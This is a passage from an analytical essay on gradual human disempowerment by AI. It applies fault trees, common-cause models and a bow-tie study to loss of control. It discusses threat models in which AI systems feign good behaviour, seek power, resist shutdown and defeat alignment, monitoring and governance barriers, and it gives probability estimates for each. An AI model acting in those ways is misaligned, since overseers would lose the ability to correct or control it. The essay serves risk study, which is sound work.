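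Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the channels will reliably protect one another, partly because the same incentives to replace people operate in all three. Repairs can also move the weakness elsewhere, as with the state income for every citizen. Similarly, a state that shields its citizens from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they see and say, while giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever has gone wrong in the culture. Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) that the economy, politics and culture are too closely coupled for damage to stay within one of them. Both arguments favour the OR gate.

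These cases show that one channel can fail to rescue another, not that it must. Tobacco companies, for example, eventually lost much of their hold on law and opinion, and in many countries courts, regulators and changing attitudes cut smoking sharply. The economic channel had damaged the other two, and they recovered. But human officials, judges and voters did all of that work, and the institutions still needed them.

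*Why do we need social singularity?* argues more broadly that the scenarios in Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include only reinforcing feedback, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked organised resistance, and people acted on what they believed a technology would do as well as on what it did. If AI provokes a similar reaction, people could win back a lost channel more often than the OR gate allows.

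Both extremes are hard to defend. The OR gate implies that a country with working elections and a lively culture could never restore its people's economic influence. The AND gate implies that people left with only a free culture could take back an automated economy and a state with automated police. The 2-of-3 gate avoids both implications, but it treats the channels as interchangeable, which they may not be. Losing the state might matter more than losing either of the others, because the state sets taxes and commands the police.

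An analyst can also draw a tree in which the top event requires the loss of the political channel and at least one of the other two. The minimal cut sets are then {P1, P2, E1, E2} and {P1, P2, C1, C2}, and the chance of the top event is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.153.

### Looking for counterexamples

An event is necessary in a fault tree if it belongs to every minimal cut set. Under the AND gate, all six basic events are necessary. Under the 2-of-3 and OR gates, none of them is. If the political channel has the special role just described, P1 and P2 are necessary and the other four are not. Whether "The state no longer needs its citizens" is a necessary condition can therefore change with how the tree combines the events, even if the evidence about states stays the same.

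A weaker condition, that institutions no longer need people in at least one channel, is necessary under all four arrangements. This follows from the AND gates lower in the tree and is close to Kulveit and colleagues' central argument. A counterexample would be a society whose people had permanently lost their influence while every institution still needed them.

Past dictatorships look like counterexamples because, as thezvi points out, many regimes have served their people badly while relying on them heavily. Kulveit and colleagues answer that such regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The top event requires a loss that people cannot reverse, so a tyranny that later falls does not count.

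A small elite with AI is a harder case. In one hypothetical, 200 people control automated police and surveillance systems, while human workers still run the farms and mines and pay most of the taxes. The rulers need the workers' labour but not their goodwill, and they no longer depend on soldiers who might disobey. The police stop every strike before it starts. Almost everyone has permanently lost their influence, even though the economy and the state still need people.

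None of the cut sets covers this history, so the tree is incomplete. The right-hand column of the first table wrongly treats needing people's work and needing their consent as the same thing. The two have usually gone together because forced labour requires many human guards. Automated police could replace those guards, and a state could then need people's work without needing their consent. Adding an event such as "the state can compel people to work without human enforcers" would fix the tree, and this event could replace P2. Thezvi thinks the ability to rebel physically is the main thing missing from the core claims of Kulveit and colleagues, although they do discuss it later in their paper, where they describe revolution as a last resort that AI surveillance could remove.

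The case counts only if "people" in the top event means most people rather than humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the debate about AI concentrating power among a few people, but they are at least as concerned that power could pass to the AI systems themselves.

A sudden takeover would also bring about the top event without any of the six basic events happening first. Sienicki and Sienicki handle this by dividing the total risk into permanent losses that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and permanent losses that do not, then adding the two. They insist that nobody may leave out the second part without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Likewise, an analyst who builds a tree for gradual loss has to add a branch for sudden takeover or reword the top event to exclude it.

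The same test works on preconditions that other writers have proposed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a single chain in which AI systems gain general capabilities, they displace human labour, and humans lose their autonomy. In a fault tree, a single chain has only one cut set, so job losses would be a necessary condition. But job losses are not necessary, because the miners lost their influence and kept their jobs.

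Other proposed conditions concern the AI systems themselves. According to thezvi, the scenario does not require them to be misaligned, to disobey or misunderstand instructions, to revolt, or to collude. But thezvi thinks Kulveit and colleagues should have stated the further assumption that AI systems will increasingly operate outside their owners' practical control. Owners who insist on directing their systems will lose to competitors who let theirs run freely. Such a loss of control may be necessary for the owners to lose influence too, but not for everyone else to lose it, because the 200 rulers keep firm control of their machines.

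The absence of effective opposition is certainly necessary, but listing it as a condition adds no information here, because "no collective action could restore their influence" already includes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios take this absence for granted. To make the condition informative, an analyst would have to name the decisions that opponents could have changed. The same paper borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether to go through it. A fault tree that describes society only on 1 January 2050 leaves out all of those decisions.

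### Necessary parts of sufficient conditions

The philosopher Mackie (1965) addresses the same problem in *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, and a well-placed sprinkler would have put the fire out. Mackie argues that the short circuit was an essential part of one set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire.

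Mackie calls this an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his notation, the fire happens if and only if "ABC or DEF or GHI" is true. A might be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the lack of a sprinkler, while DEF and GHI are other ways to start a fire. Each group is what engineers call a minimal cut set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* notes that a similar scheme became the basis of the "sufficient cause model".

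With an OR gate or a 2-of-3 gate at the top, all six basic events are INUS conditions. Under the OR gate, for example, P2 alone is not enough to cause the top event. It is an essential part of {P1, P2}, which is enough, but people could also lose their influence in other ways. Someone who calls P2 "a necessary condition of disempowerment" has probably noticed that it is essential to one route and assumed it is essential to all of them. Under the AND gate there is only one route, so P2 is necessary.

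Claims of necessity are also easier to refute than claims of sufficiency. If {P1, P2} is enough to cause the top event, it remains enough when someone finds another route, but a new route that avoids P2 refutes the claim that P2 is necessary, as the automated police example did. Calling a condition necessary therefore means claiming to know all the routes. An engineer can come close to knowing them for a pump, but for a whole society it is safer to say "necessary for the routes identified so far".

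Even within a single route, an INUS condition may be replaceable. Mackie allows that A and K might each produce the same result when combined with the same other conditions. The ability to compel work without human enforcers could replace P2 in this way, with P1 unchanged. A government could then preserve its dependence on human workers and still fail to prevent the loss of human influence.

Mackie's idea of a causal field, the background against which one looks for a difference, also explains why some necessary conditions never appear in the tree. "What causes influenza?" could mean "Why do some people get influenza and others not?" or "Among people exposed to the virus, why do only some become ill?" In the second question, the virus is part of the causal field. Capable AI is likewise part of the tree's causal field, so none of the six basic events is about how capable AI is. Someone deciding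 whether to build such systems needs a tree that includes this condition.

Regularity theories such as Mackie's have lost ground among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) traces the decline to David Lewis, who criticised them in 1973 and proposed analysing causes through counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Prevention depends on a counterfactual question: would people have kept their influence if this event had not happened?

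An event can be necessary in one actual case, because it belongs to every cut set that occurred, without being necessary in general. In one of Mackie's examples, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. The wicket-keeper cannot bat, and the substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure would have been enough to lose the match, so preventing only one would not have saved it. Preventing the injury would have, although a team can lose without any injury.

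### The dispute over long chains

Arguments about AI risk often list conditions that must all hold and multiply their probabilities. In a well-known report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith split the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to reach about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

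Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, calls the usual error in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. People divide an outcome into many stages and give each a moderate probability, so the product is small almost regardless of the subject. They tend not to raise the probabilities of later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having happened. They also tend to leave out other routes to the outcome.

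Assuming that events are independent can greatly understate the probability of the single cut set under the AND gate. If each of the six events has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, the chance that all six happen is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If instead the first has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%. The second calculation may be closer to the truth, because if firms can manage without workers, states can probably manage without officials.

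Defenders of long chains reply that the steps are real requirements. If an outcome needs six things to happen, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, whether or not they are independent. Listing the steps also lets critics identify which ones they dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki take this side, arguing that every step needs its own evidence, since evidence that AI could do serious damage is not evidence that people could never recover.

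But they also object to multiplying one fixed list of factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of AI risk. A factor that one route to harm requires may be irrelevant to another. For example, a person with harmful aims could do great damage with a system that has little autonomy and follows instructions perfectly. In a fault tree, the analyst gives each alternative route its own cut set and multiplies only within a cut set.

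Under the "no miracles" rule of Stamatelatos and colleagues, an analyst may not assume that an unexpected failure will stop a fault from spreading. If part of the system would block the fault by working normally, the tree must include that part's failure, joined by an AND gate. An analyst therefore can't give a step in such a chain a low probability just because "something will surely stop it." "The courts would stop it" could be a reason, but then the tree must include "the courts fail to stop it," with its own evidence. The rule supports the critics who want opposition included, and it requires them to specify who would oppose what.

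Multiplying can also make the risk look too high. A person can make disaster seem likely by listing more and more independent routes to it. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster. An example of this argument is thezvi's conclusion that "we face many different ways to die", which comes with a complaint that people insist on hearing only one scenario. The argument is sound if the routes are distinct and each has been worked out. If several are versions of the same story, counting them separately overstates the risk, just as treating related steps as independent understates it.

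People who expect disempowerment and people who doubt it often both multiply probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. Engineers can turn any fault tree into a success tree, which shows what has to go right, by swapping its AND and OR gates. If the fault tree has an OR gate, losing any one channel causes disempowerment, so people have to keep the economic, political and cultural channels. With an independent 70% chance of keeping each, they have only a 34% chance of keeping all three. If it has an AND gate, disempowerment requires the loss of all three. Someone who calls disempowerment unlikely because so much would have to go wrong has already assumed that people can use one surviving channel to restore the others.

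## What if one cause runs through every branch?

The calculated probability of the top event ranges from 0.027 under an AND gate to 0.657 under an OR gate, if people lose the three channels independently. That is hard to believe when all three are exposed to the same technology.

### How engineers count common causes

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several components fail at once or within a short time, as when the cold spell disabled the spacecraft's fuel cells and battery. Stamatelatos and colleagues list four typical causes: a shared flaw in design or material, an installation error, a maintenance error, and a harsh environment such as vibration or moisture. For example, installers have fitted check valves backwards, and nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards.

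The handbook illustrates the effect with three redundant components, such as relief valves or hydraulic pumps, in a system that fails only if all three fail. Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. But if 1% of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the other two, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the chance of losing all three in this way is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the independent figure.

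This is the beta-factor model, the most common way to handle the problem. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If β is small and each of n components fails with probability p, the chance of losing all of them is roughly βp + pⁿ. Adding components shrinks only the second term. A fourth pump would cut the chance of all the pumps failing independently from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but the overall chance of losing them all would stay at about one in 100,000.

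Engineers can reduce common causes by using different kinds of safeguards. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protective systems that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources. It also warns that a very reliable barrier may add little if it shares its main weakness with another barrier.

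By this standard, the three channels look like a good design, because people use different means in each. A rigged election, for example, would damage one channel much more than the others. But competition from machines could weaken all three. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose influence mainly because of "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions".

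### Adding a common factor to the tree

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common causes from propagation. A common cause, such as shared AI models, infrastructure or operating conditions, can make several systems fail together without any of them harming the others. In propagation, one failure causes another, as when falling wages reduce a government's tax revenue. The calculation below includes a common cause but not the effects that channels have on one another over time.

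Suppose the common factor is "AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people", with a 0.25 probability of holding by 2050. People lose each channel with probability 0.9 if it holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. Once we know whether the factor holds, the losses are independent. These numbers are invented, but they keep the overall chance of losing each channel at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Under the AND gate, the chance of the top event is now 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.183. Under a 2-of-3 gate, the chance of losing at least two channels is 0.972 if the factor holds and 0.028 if it doesn't, so the chance of the top event is 0.25 × 0.972 + 0.75 × 0.028 = 0.264. Under the OR gate, people avoid the top event only if they keep all three channels, which has probability 0.25 × 0.1³ + 0.75 × 0.9³ = 0.547, so the chance of the top event is 0.453.

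The risk has risen under two gates and fallen under the third. The reason is easier to see from the number of channels lost.

| Channels lost | Probability if independent | Probability with the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.547 |
| Exactly one | 0.441 | 0.189 |
| Exactly two | 0.189 | 0.081 |
| All three | 0.027 | 0.183 |

People lose 0.9 channels on average in both columns. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, expected losses add up in the same way whether or not they are independent, but dependence can change the chance of several severe losses at once. Here, the common factor makes losing none and losing all three more likely. This should slightly reassure anyone who thinks that losing one channel is enough for disaster. But the chance of losing all three is now almost seven times higher, which should worry anyone counting on a surviving channel to rescue the others.

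Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that when failures tend to occur together, a system that needs every step to work becomes safer, while a system that relies on backups becomes more dangerous. Li studies chains of AI decisions in network security, but the proof applies to any events with this kind of dependence.

The strength of the dependence also determines how much the choice of gate matters. In every row of the next table, people have a 0.3 chance of losing each channel.

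| Dependence between channels | AND | 2-of-3 | OR | OR divided by AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.657 | 24 |
| Weaker factor: 0.6 if it holds, 0.2 if not | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.600 | 10 |
| Stronger factor: 0.9 if it holds, 0.1 if not | 0.183 | 0.264 | 0.453 | 2.5 |
| Complete: channels always fall together | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1 |

With the stronger factor, the common cause matters more than the gate. Under any of the gates, the chance of the top event is higher by about 0.73 or more if AI will do nearly all work more cheaply than if it won't. Under the AND gate, for example, the chance is 0.729 if the factor holds and 0.001 if it doesn't. While we remain unsure about the factor, the choice of gate changes the chance by at most 0.27. So a long dispute about whether voters could restore lost wages might be less useful than better evidence about what AI will be able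 to do, and at what cost. With the weaker factor, the choice of gate matters about as much as the factor, or more.

The effect is much smaller than in the handbook's example, where a common cause raised the risk 10,000-fold. The pumps in that example were so reliable that losing all three independently was almost impossible, so even a rare shared flaw could easily be the likelier way to lose them all. A channel with a 30% chance of being lost is far less reliable, so a common cause multiplies the risk by less.

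### How strongly are the channels linked?

Engineers estimate β from failure records, but nobody has such records for channels of influence. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that when data are poor, analysts often assume a high β to see whether the answer changes much. The answer changes a great deal under the AND gate in the three-channel tree, where the chance of the top event rises from 0.027 with no dependence to 0.3 with complete dependence.

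Even a historian who had measured how often each pair of channels declined together, such as economic and political influence, would not know how often all three did. Li proves that for three or more events, knowing the probability of each event and each pair is not enough to determine the chance that at least one event happens. With the stronger factor, people lose any given pair of channels with probability 0.21. Other patterns of dependence would give the same probabilities for each channel and each pair, but the chance of losing all three could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.21.

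A measured link between two failures can also come merely from how they are defined. Li studied a system in which one AI step classified network traffic and the next identified the specific attack. When the first step's answer limited the options open to the second, a mistake in the first made a mistake in the second almost certain, and the measured correlation was close to 1. When Li gave the second step a separate task, the correlation fell to between 0 and 0.78, depending on the task. An index of human influence could have the same problem. If it counted falling wages as an economic loss and falling income tax as a political one, economic and political influence would seem to decline together even if votes mattered as much as ever.

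The closest evidence from AI safety concerns technical safeguards rather than institutions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, and nine of them add no protection.

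Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. Five of the conditions could defeat all three, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an AI system that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Six of the seven techniques could fail if the system generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way. The exception is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than competing systems, so companies would have little reason to adopt it.

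Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. But it shows how safeguards that look different can share a weakness because they depend on the same thing, in this case the standard way of training AI models. Voting, striking and teaching may likewise all depend on somebody still needing the people who do them.

### One event in every cut set

An analyst can also put the common cause into the logic of the tree. E2, P2 and C2 are the events that firms, the state and culture, respectively, no longer need people. The analyst can treat all three as a single event, N, that institutions in general no longer need people.

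In Boolean algebra, AND is written as multiplication and OR as addition. Requiring the same event twice is the same as requiring it once, so N × N = N. Under an AND gate at the top, (E1 × N) × (P1 × N) × (C1 × N) therefore simplifies to N × E1 × P1 × C1.

| Top gate | Cut sets with three separate events | Cut sets with one shared event |
|---|---|---|
| AND | one set of six events | {N, E1, P1, C1} |
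| 2-of-3 | three sets of four events | {N, E1, P1}, {N, E1, C1}, {N, P1, C1} |
| OR | three sets of two events | {N, E1}, {N, P1}, {N, C1} |

N is in every cut set, so it is necessary for the top event under all three gates, unlike the three separate events. Preventing N would therefore be enough to prevent the top event. Under the AND gate, four things now have to go wrong instead of six, so the old picture of six separate obstacles is misleading.

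The tree can be redrawn to make this obvious. Stamatelatos and colleagues show that "A and either B or C" is equivalent to "A and B, or A and C", and conclude that a problem has many correct fault trees. With the OR gate, an analyst could therefore put N directly beneath the top event, joined by an AND gate to "people have lost explicit control of at least one channel". Giving one event three different names would be a mistake. The handbook tells analysts to use the same identifier wherever a human error that causes several failures appears in the tree, so that it counts as a single event in the calculation.

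Merging the three events is a strong assumption. Software might replace office workers and scriptwriters years before robots could replace soldiers, so firms and culture would stop needing people well before the state did. The handbook describes a looser arrangement in which an OR gate joins the common cause to each separate failure. E2 would then happen if N happened or if firms alone stopped needing people. With an AND gate at the top, the tree has two minimal cut sets. One is {N, E1, P1, C1}, and the other has six events and doesn't require N, because each institution stops needing people for its own reasons.

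The looser arrangement is easier to defend, because nobody has shown that the three kinds of dependence must disappear together.

### A bow-tie for the loss of human control

A bow-tie diagram places an undesired event at its centre, like the knot of a bow tie. Threats that could lead to the event are on the left, with barriers meant to prevent it. Its possible consequences are on the right, with barriers meant to limit the damage. Analysts can calculate the left side with a fault tree and the right side with an event tree, which works forward from an event to its outcomes.

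*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) applies this method to the loss of human control over an advanced AI system that can pursue its own strategy. The researchers chose six threats that could arise by 2070 and gave each two or three preventive barriers. They took their estimates from published work and expert surveys. They multiplied each threat's probability by the chance that all its barriers would fail, then added the six results. The figures below use their central values.

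| Threat | Chance of threat | Chance that all barriers fail | Chance of losing control this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.4 | 2.0% |
| AI feigns good behaviour | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI defeats attempts to shut it down | 0.14 | 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 2.2% |
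| People misuse obedient AI | 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.5% |

The total is about 12.4%. The researchers also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. They set a lowest, most likely and highest value for each input and drew from that range in each run. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The study lists 17 barriers against the six threats, but only 11 are different. Limits on computing power and techniques for keeping AI aligned with human aims each protect against three threats. International governance and tools for inspecting AI systems each protect against two. Yet the study assumes that all barriers fail independently. It also treats the threats as mutually exclusive, with negligible overlap. These two assumptions cause errors in opposite directions.

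The independence assumption makes each threat's figure too low if its barriers tend to fail together. According to the study's notes, containment becomes less effective as AI grows more capable, alignment techniques scale poorly to superintelligence, and inspection tools lag behind capabilities. One very capable system could therefore defeat several barriers at once. For an AI system that feigns good behaviour, the most reliable barrier fails 45% of the time. If the other two failed whenever that one did, the chance of losing control this way would be 0.2 × 0.45 = 9%, more than three times the figure in the table.

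Adding the six results overstates the chance that at least one threat gets through, because any future in which several threats get through is counted several times. For example, a single AI system could feign good behaviour, gather resources and resist being shut down. The six results add up to 12.4%. If the threats and barriers were all independent, the chance would be 11.8%. If each repeated barrier either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, it would be about 11.4%.

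Assuming that the barriers fail independently could cause a much larger error than adding the probabilities. Suppose one underlying cause made all the barriers fail together as often as their individual failure rates allow, while the threats remained independent. The chance of losing control would then be about 27%, even without double counting. This is an extreme case, and the true figure might be anywhere between the study's estimate and 27%, but the estimate could easily be too low by a factor of two.

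Assuming independence also narrows the 90% interval, which runs from 11.3% to 14.4%. When a simulation draws each input separately, high values for some inputs tend to cancel out low values for others. When the researchers moved all six threat probabilities together, the result fell to 8.2% at their lowest values and rose to 17.9% at their highest, both well outside the interval.

The inputs are probably wrong together, because many of them rely on the same few sources, including Joe Carlsmith's report, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a survey of AI researchers. If the estimates in those sources are too optimistic about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, several threat probabilities will be too low at once. When several events use the same data, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend "coupled" sampling, in which each run draws one value and uses it for all of them. The bow-tie study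 draws its inputs independently, so one run could assume that alignment techniques work well against one threat and badly against another. The handbook also suggests 10,000 or more runs, but extra runs would not widen the interval much, because they would still draw the inputs independently.

Shared uncertainty can raise the average result as well as widen the range. Suppose two barriers have the same unknown failure rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average is 0.3, so drawing the two rates separately gives an average chance of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 that both fail. Using the same rate for both gives the average of 0.01 and 0.25, which is 0.13. This can happen even if the barriers do not affect each other, as long as an expert who has misjudged one has probably misjudged the other.

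The researchers acknowledge much of this. They describe their inputs as subjective and highly uncertain, and say they inferred the ranges for many barriers because no source gave one. They attribute the narrow interval to the consistency of the model, and warn that assuming independence may understate correlated failures. They chose loss of control because they could find enough published probabilities for no other scenario, and stopped at 2070 because forecasts become too uncertain after that. They aimed to provide a framework that others could improve with new data. The 12.8% is best read as the result of one set of assumptions, and the interval is a poor guide to how far those assumptions might be from the truth.

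Human disempowerment appears on the right side of the bow-tie, in the same category as marginalisation and extinction. Three barriers are supposed to prevent it once people have lost control: emergency shutdown, emergency isolation, and international governance and enforcement. Their failure probabilities are 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5, so the chance of disempowerment is about 0.128 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5, or 3%. But international governance is also a preventive barrier on the left, against power-seeking AI and misuse. If people lost control because governments had failed to cooperate, giving those governments a 50% chance of cooperating afterwards would be optimistic. If they were certain to fail again, the chance that all three barriers failed would double, from about 23% to 46%.

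## Can a fault tree represent feedback and slow change?

In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the channels share a common cause and also weaken one another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers may lobby for laws that let it replace more. An ordinary fault tree can't represent this feedback loop because it shows a system at a single point in time.

### Cutting the loop

Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault tree analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, define a fault tree as a directed acyclic graph. Its lines run from causes to effects and never loop back, so no event can be one of its own causes.

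Stamatelatos and colleagues use the space shuttle to illustrate the difficulty. The orbiter sent control signals to the main engine, and the engine sent signals back, so a fault in either could disable the other. An analyst who traced the engine's failure to the orbiter, and the orbiter's failure to the engine, would conclude that the engine failed because the engine failed. They avoid this circularity by counting only failures that begin inside each system. The engine fails because of its own internal fault, or because an internal fault in the orbiter spoiled the signal. The orbiter gets a separate tree, drawn the same way.

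Cutting the loop loses very little in the case of a shuttle, because engineers want to know which part to fix, and going round the loop again would not reveal any new parts. But suppose the two systems are the economy and the state. After the cut, the tree shows people losing influence over the state because of something that began in either the state or the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whatever began the decline could be minor, because the two losses keep enlarging each other. The cut tree would still include these minor causes, but it would leave out the process that makes them serious.

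### Losses that outlast their causes

Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, warns against simply deleting a loop and works out when cutting it gives the right answer. A cut works if the tree has only AND and OR gates, or gates built from them, and if failed components cannot be repaired. The analyst can then assume, at the cut, that the looped event has not happened. If repairs are possible, the same basic events can be consistent with two different outcomes, and only the system's history shows which is correct.

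Porotsky's abstract example is easy to apply to human influence. People lose influence over the economy if there is a slump, or if they have lost influence over the state and firms can exploit that. They lose influence over the state if there is a coup, or if they have lost influence over the economy and money can buy laws.

In one country, people lose their economic influence in a slump. During the slump, firms learn to exploit a weak electorate and lobbyists begin to buy laws, so people lose their influence over the state as well. They regain neither kind of influence when the slump ends, because each loss now sustains the other. In a second country, firms and lobbyists gain the same powers, but no slump or coup ever happens and people keep their influence.

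Both countries end with the same basic events: there is no slump or coup, firms could exploit a weak electorate, and money could buy laws. An analyst who cut the loop and checked the cut sets would find nothing wrong in either country, but would be mistaken about the first. People there have suffered the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues fear most, one that remains after its original cause is gone.

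Corrective feedback creates a different problem, because it can make a tree contradict itself. Suppose AI takes most jobs unless people revolt, and people revolt only if AI has taken most jobs. If AI has taken most jobs, people revolt, which means it hasn't taken them. If it hasn't, nobody revolts, which means it has. Katoen and Stoelinga point out in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods* that ordinary fault trees have no NOT gates, or "inverters", so engineers don't run into this contradiction. Without NOT gates, an extra failure can never prevent the top event. That is sensible for pumps, but it means an ordinary fault tree can't represent a loss that provokes people into reversing it.

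### A copy of each event for each year

Feedback takes time, so an analyst can represent it in a fault tree by giving each event a date. For example, lost economic influence in 2031 contributes to lost political influence in 2032, which contributes to a further economic loss in 2033. No event causes itself, so the analyst can draw this as a tree. If the analyst allows a NOT gate, the tree can also show a revolt in 2032 reversing the job losses of 2031 without contradiction.

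Stamatelatos and colleagues describe how to divide events by time. An OR gate splits "the pump fails" into "the pump fails in the first interval" and "the pump fails in the second interval", each with its own failure rate. A cut set belongs to the latest interval among its events, because the last failure completes the set.

Dividing time into intervals makes the tree much larger. With an AND gate at the top, the tree for gradual disempowerment had a single cut set of six events. If each event could happen in any of 30 years, that one set would become 729 million (30⁶) cut sets. The handbook recommends specialised software for large trees with many intervals.

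It also describes a less cumbersome approach, in which the analyst calculates one interval at a time and starts each calculation from the previous results. The tree can change between intervals, so an analyst could draw one for a country whose ministries still employ people and another for the same country once they no longer do. This partly answers the objection that each automated ministry changes the system under study. However, somebody still has to predict the changes, and within each interval an event still either happens or does not.

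### Gates for order and dependence

Joanne Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). These trees add gates for cases where the order of events matters or one failure forces another.

A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to happen in a particular order. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a machine with a main unit, a backup, and a switch that activates the backup. If the main unit fails first, the backup takes over, and a later failure of the switch does no harm. If the switch fails first, the backup can't take over, and the machine stops when the main unit fails. With constant failure rates, the chance that the switch fails first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the switch fails at 1% a year and the main unit at 3%, the chance is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%.

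Order could matter in the same way for human influence. If firms stop needing workers while votes still count, voters can claim a share of the profits. If votes stop counting first, people have no way to claim that share when their wages disappear. An ordinary AND gate gives the same output for both orders.

A functional-dependency gate has a trigger that forces other events to happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues use a pair of these gates for a spacecraft whose power system needs thermal control and whose thermal control needs power, so if either fails, the other fails too. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), a study carried out with BMW, uses the same kind of gate to connect the parts of a self-driving system. If one part's output is faulty, the gate makes the next part's input faulty too, even when the parts form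 a loop.

Some fault trees can therefore represent a loop. But in this loop, each failure is complete and causes the next instantly. If a pair of these gates joined the economy and the state, people would lose influence over both as soon as they lost it over either. In gradual disempowerment, a partial loss of influence over one would cause a further partial loss over the other some time later.

### Turning the tree into a Markov model

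Software usually solves a dynamic fault tree by translating it into a Markov model, a list of every state the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The machine with a backup has four states: everything works, the backup has taken over, the switch has failed unnoticed, or the whole system has failed. The software starts with everything working, fails one component at a time, and checks each new state against the tree to see whether the system has failed. Calculus then gives the probability of each state at any time.

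The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Six yes-or-no events have 2⁶, or 64, combinations. If their order also matters, there are 1,957 possible histories. If each event had ten levels instead of two, there would be a million combinations, even ignoring order.

Katoen and Stoelinga report that dynamic trees used in practice lead to Markov models with millions or even billions of states, but that newer techniques can analyse large trees in minutes. Ghadhab and colleagues did so for trees with up to 300 elements. Data are a more serious obstacle than computing power, because every move between states needs a rate. To model a society, an analyst would have to know how quickly courts lose their independence when wages have halved but voter turnout has not, and the same for every other combination of conditions.

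The translation also loses much of what made the tree attractive, because it produces a set of probabilities that change over time instead of a short list of conditions to prevent. Katoen and Stoelinga note that minimal cut sets are no longer enough to analyse a tree once order matters. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) raises the same objection to Markov models and develops a way to handle order without them.

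### Repair and wear

Stamatelatos and colleagues explain the Markov method only for systems that nobody repairs. Budde (2022) describes repairable fault trees, in which failed components can return to service and which engineers can use to compare repair strategies. *Zen and the art of railway maintenance* (Ruijters, 2018) uses fault trees to study inspections, repairs and replacements. Too little maintenance leads to failures, while too much wastes money and can cause accidents.

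Wear is harder to represent, because many of these models assume a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, a part that has run for 20 years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Fault maintenance trees avoid this by giving each part several levels of decay. *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) instead allows failure times to follow other probability distributions.

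Ghadhab and colleagues also include "degraded" states, in which a car still drives safely but has lost some functions. They calculate how long a degraded car is expected to last before it fails, and what share of failures happen without any degraded stage. The same two figures would be valuable for a society, because they would estimate how long people have to act after losing their first channel and how often they would lose every channel without that warning.

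Fault trees can therefore represent repair and gradual wear, at least for equipment. Track wear does not make railway engineers any worse at repairing track, but the people who would have to reverse a society's loss of influence are the ones losing that influence.

### The same tree for three different futures

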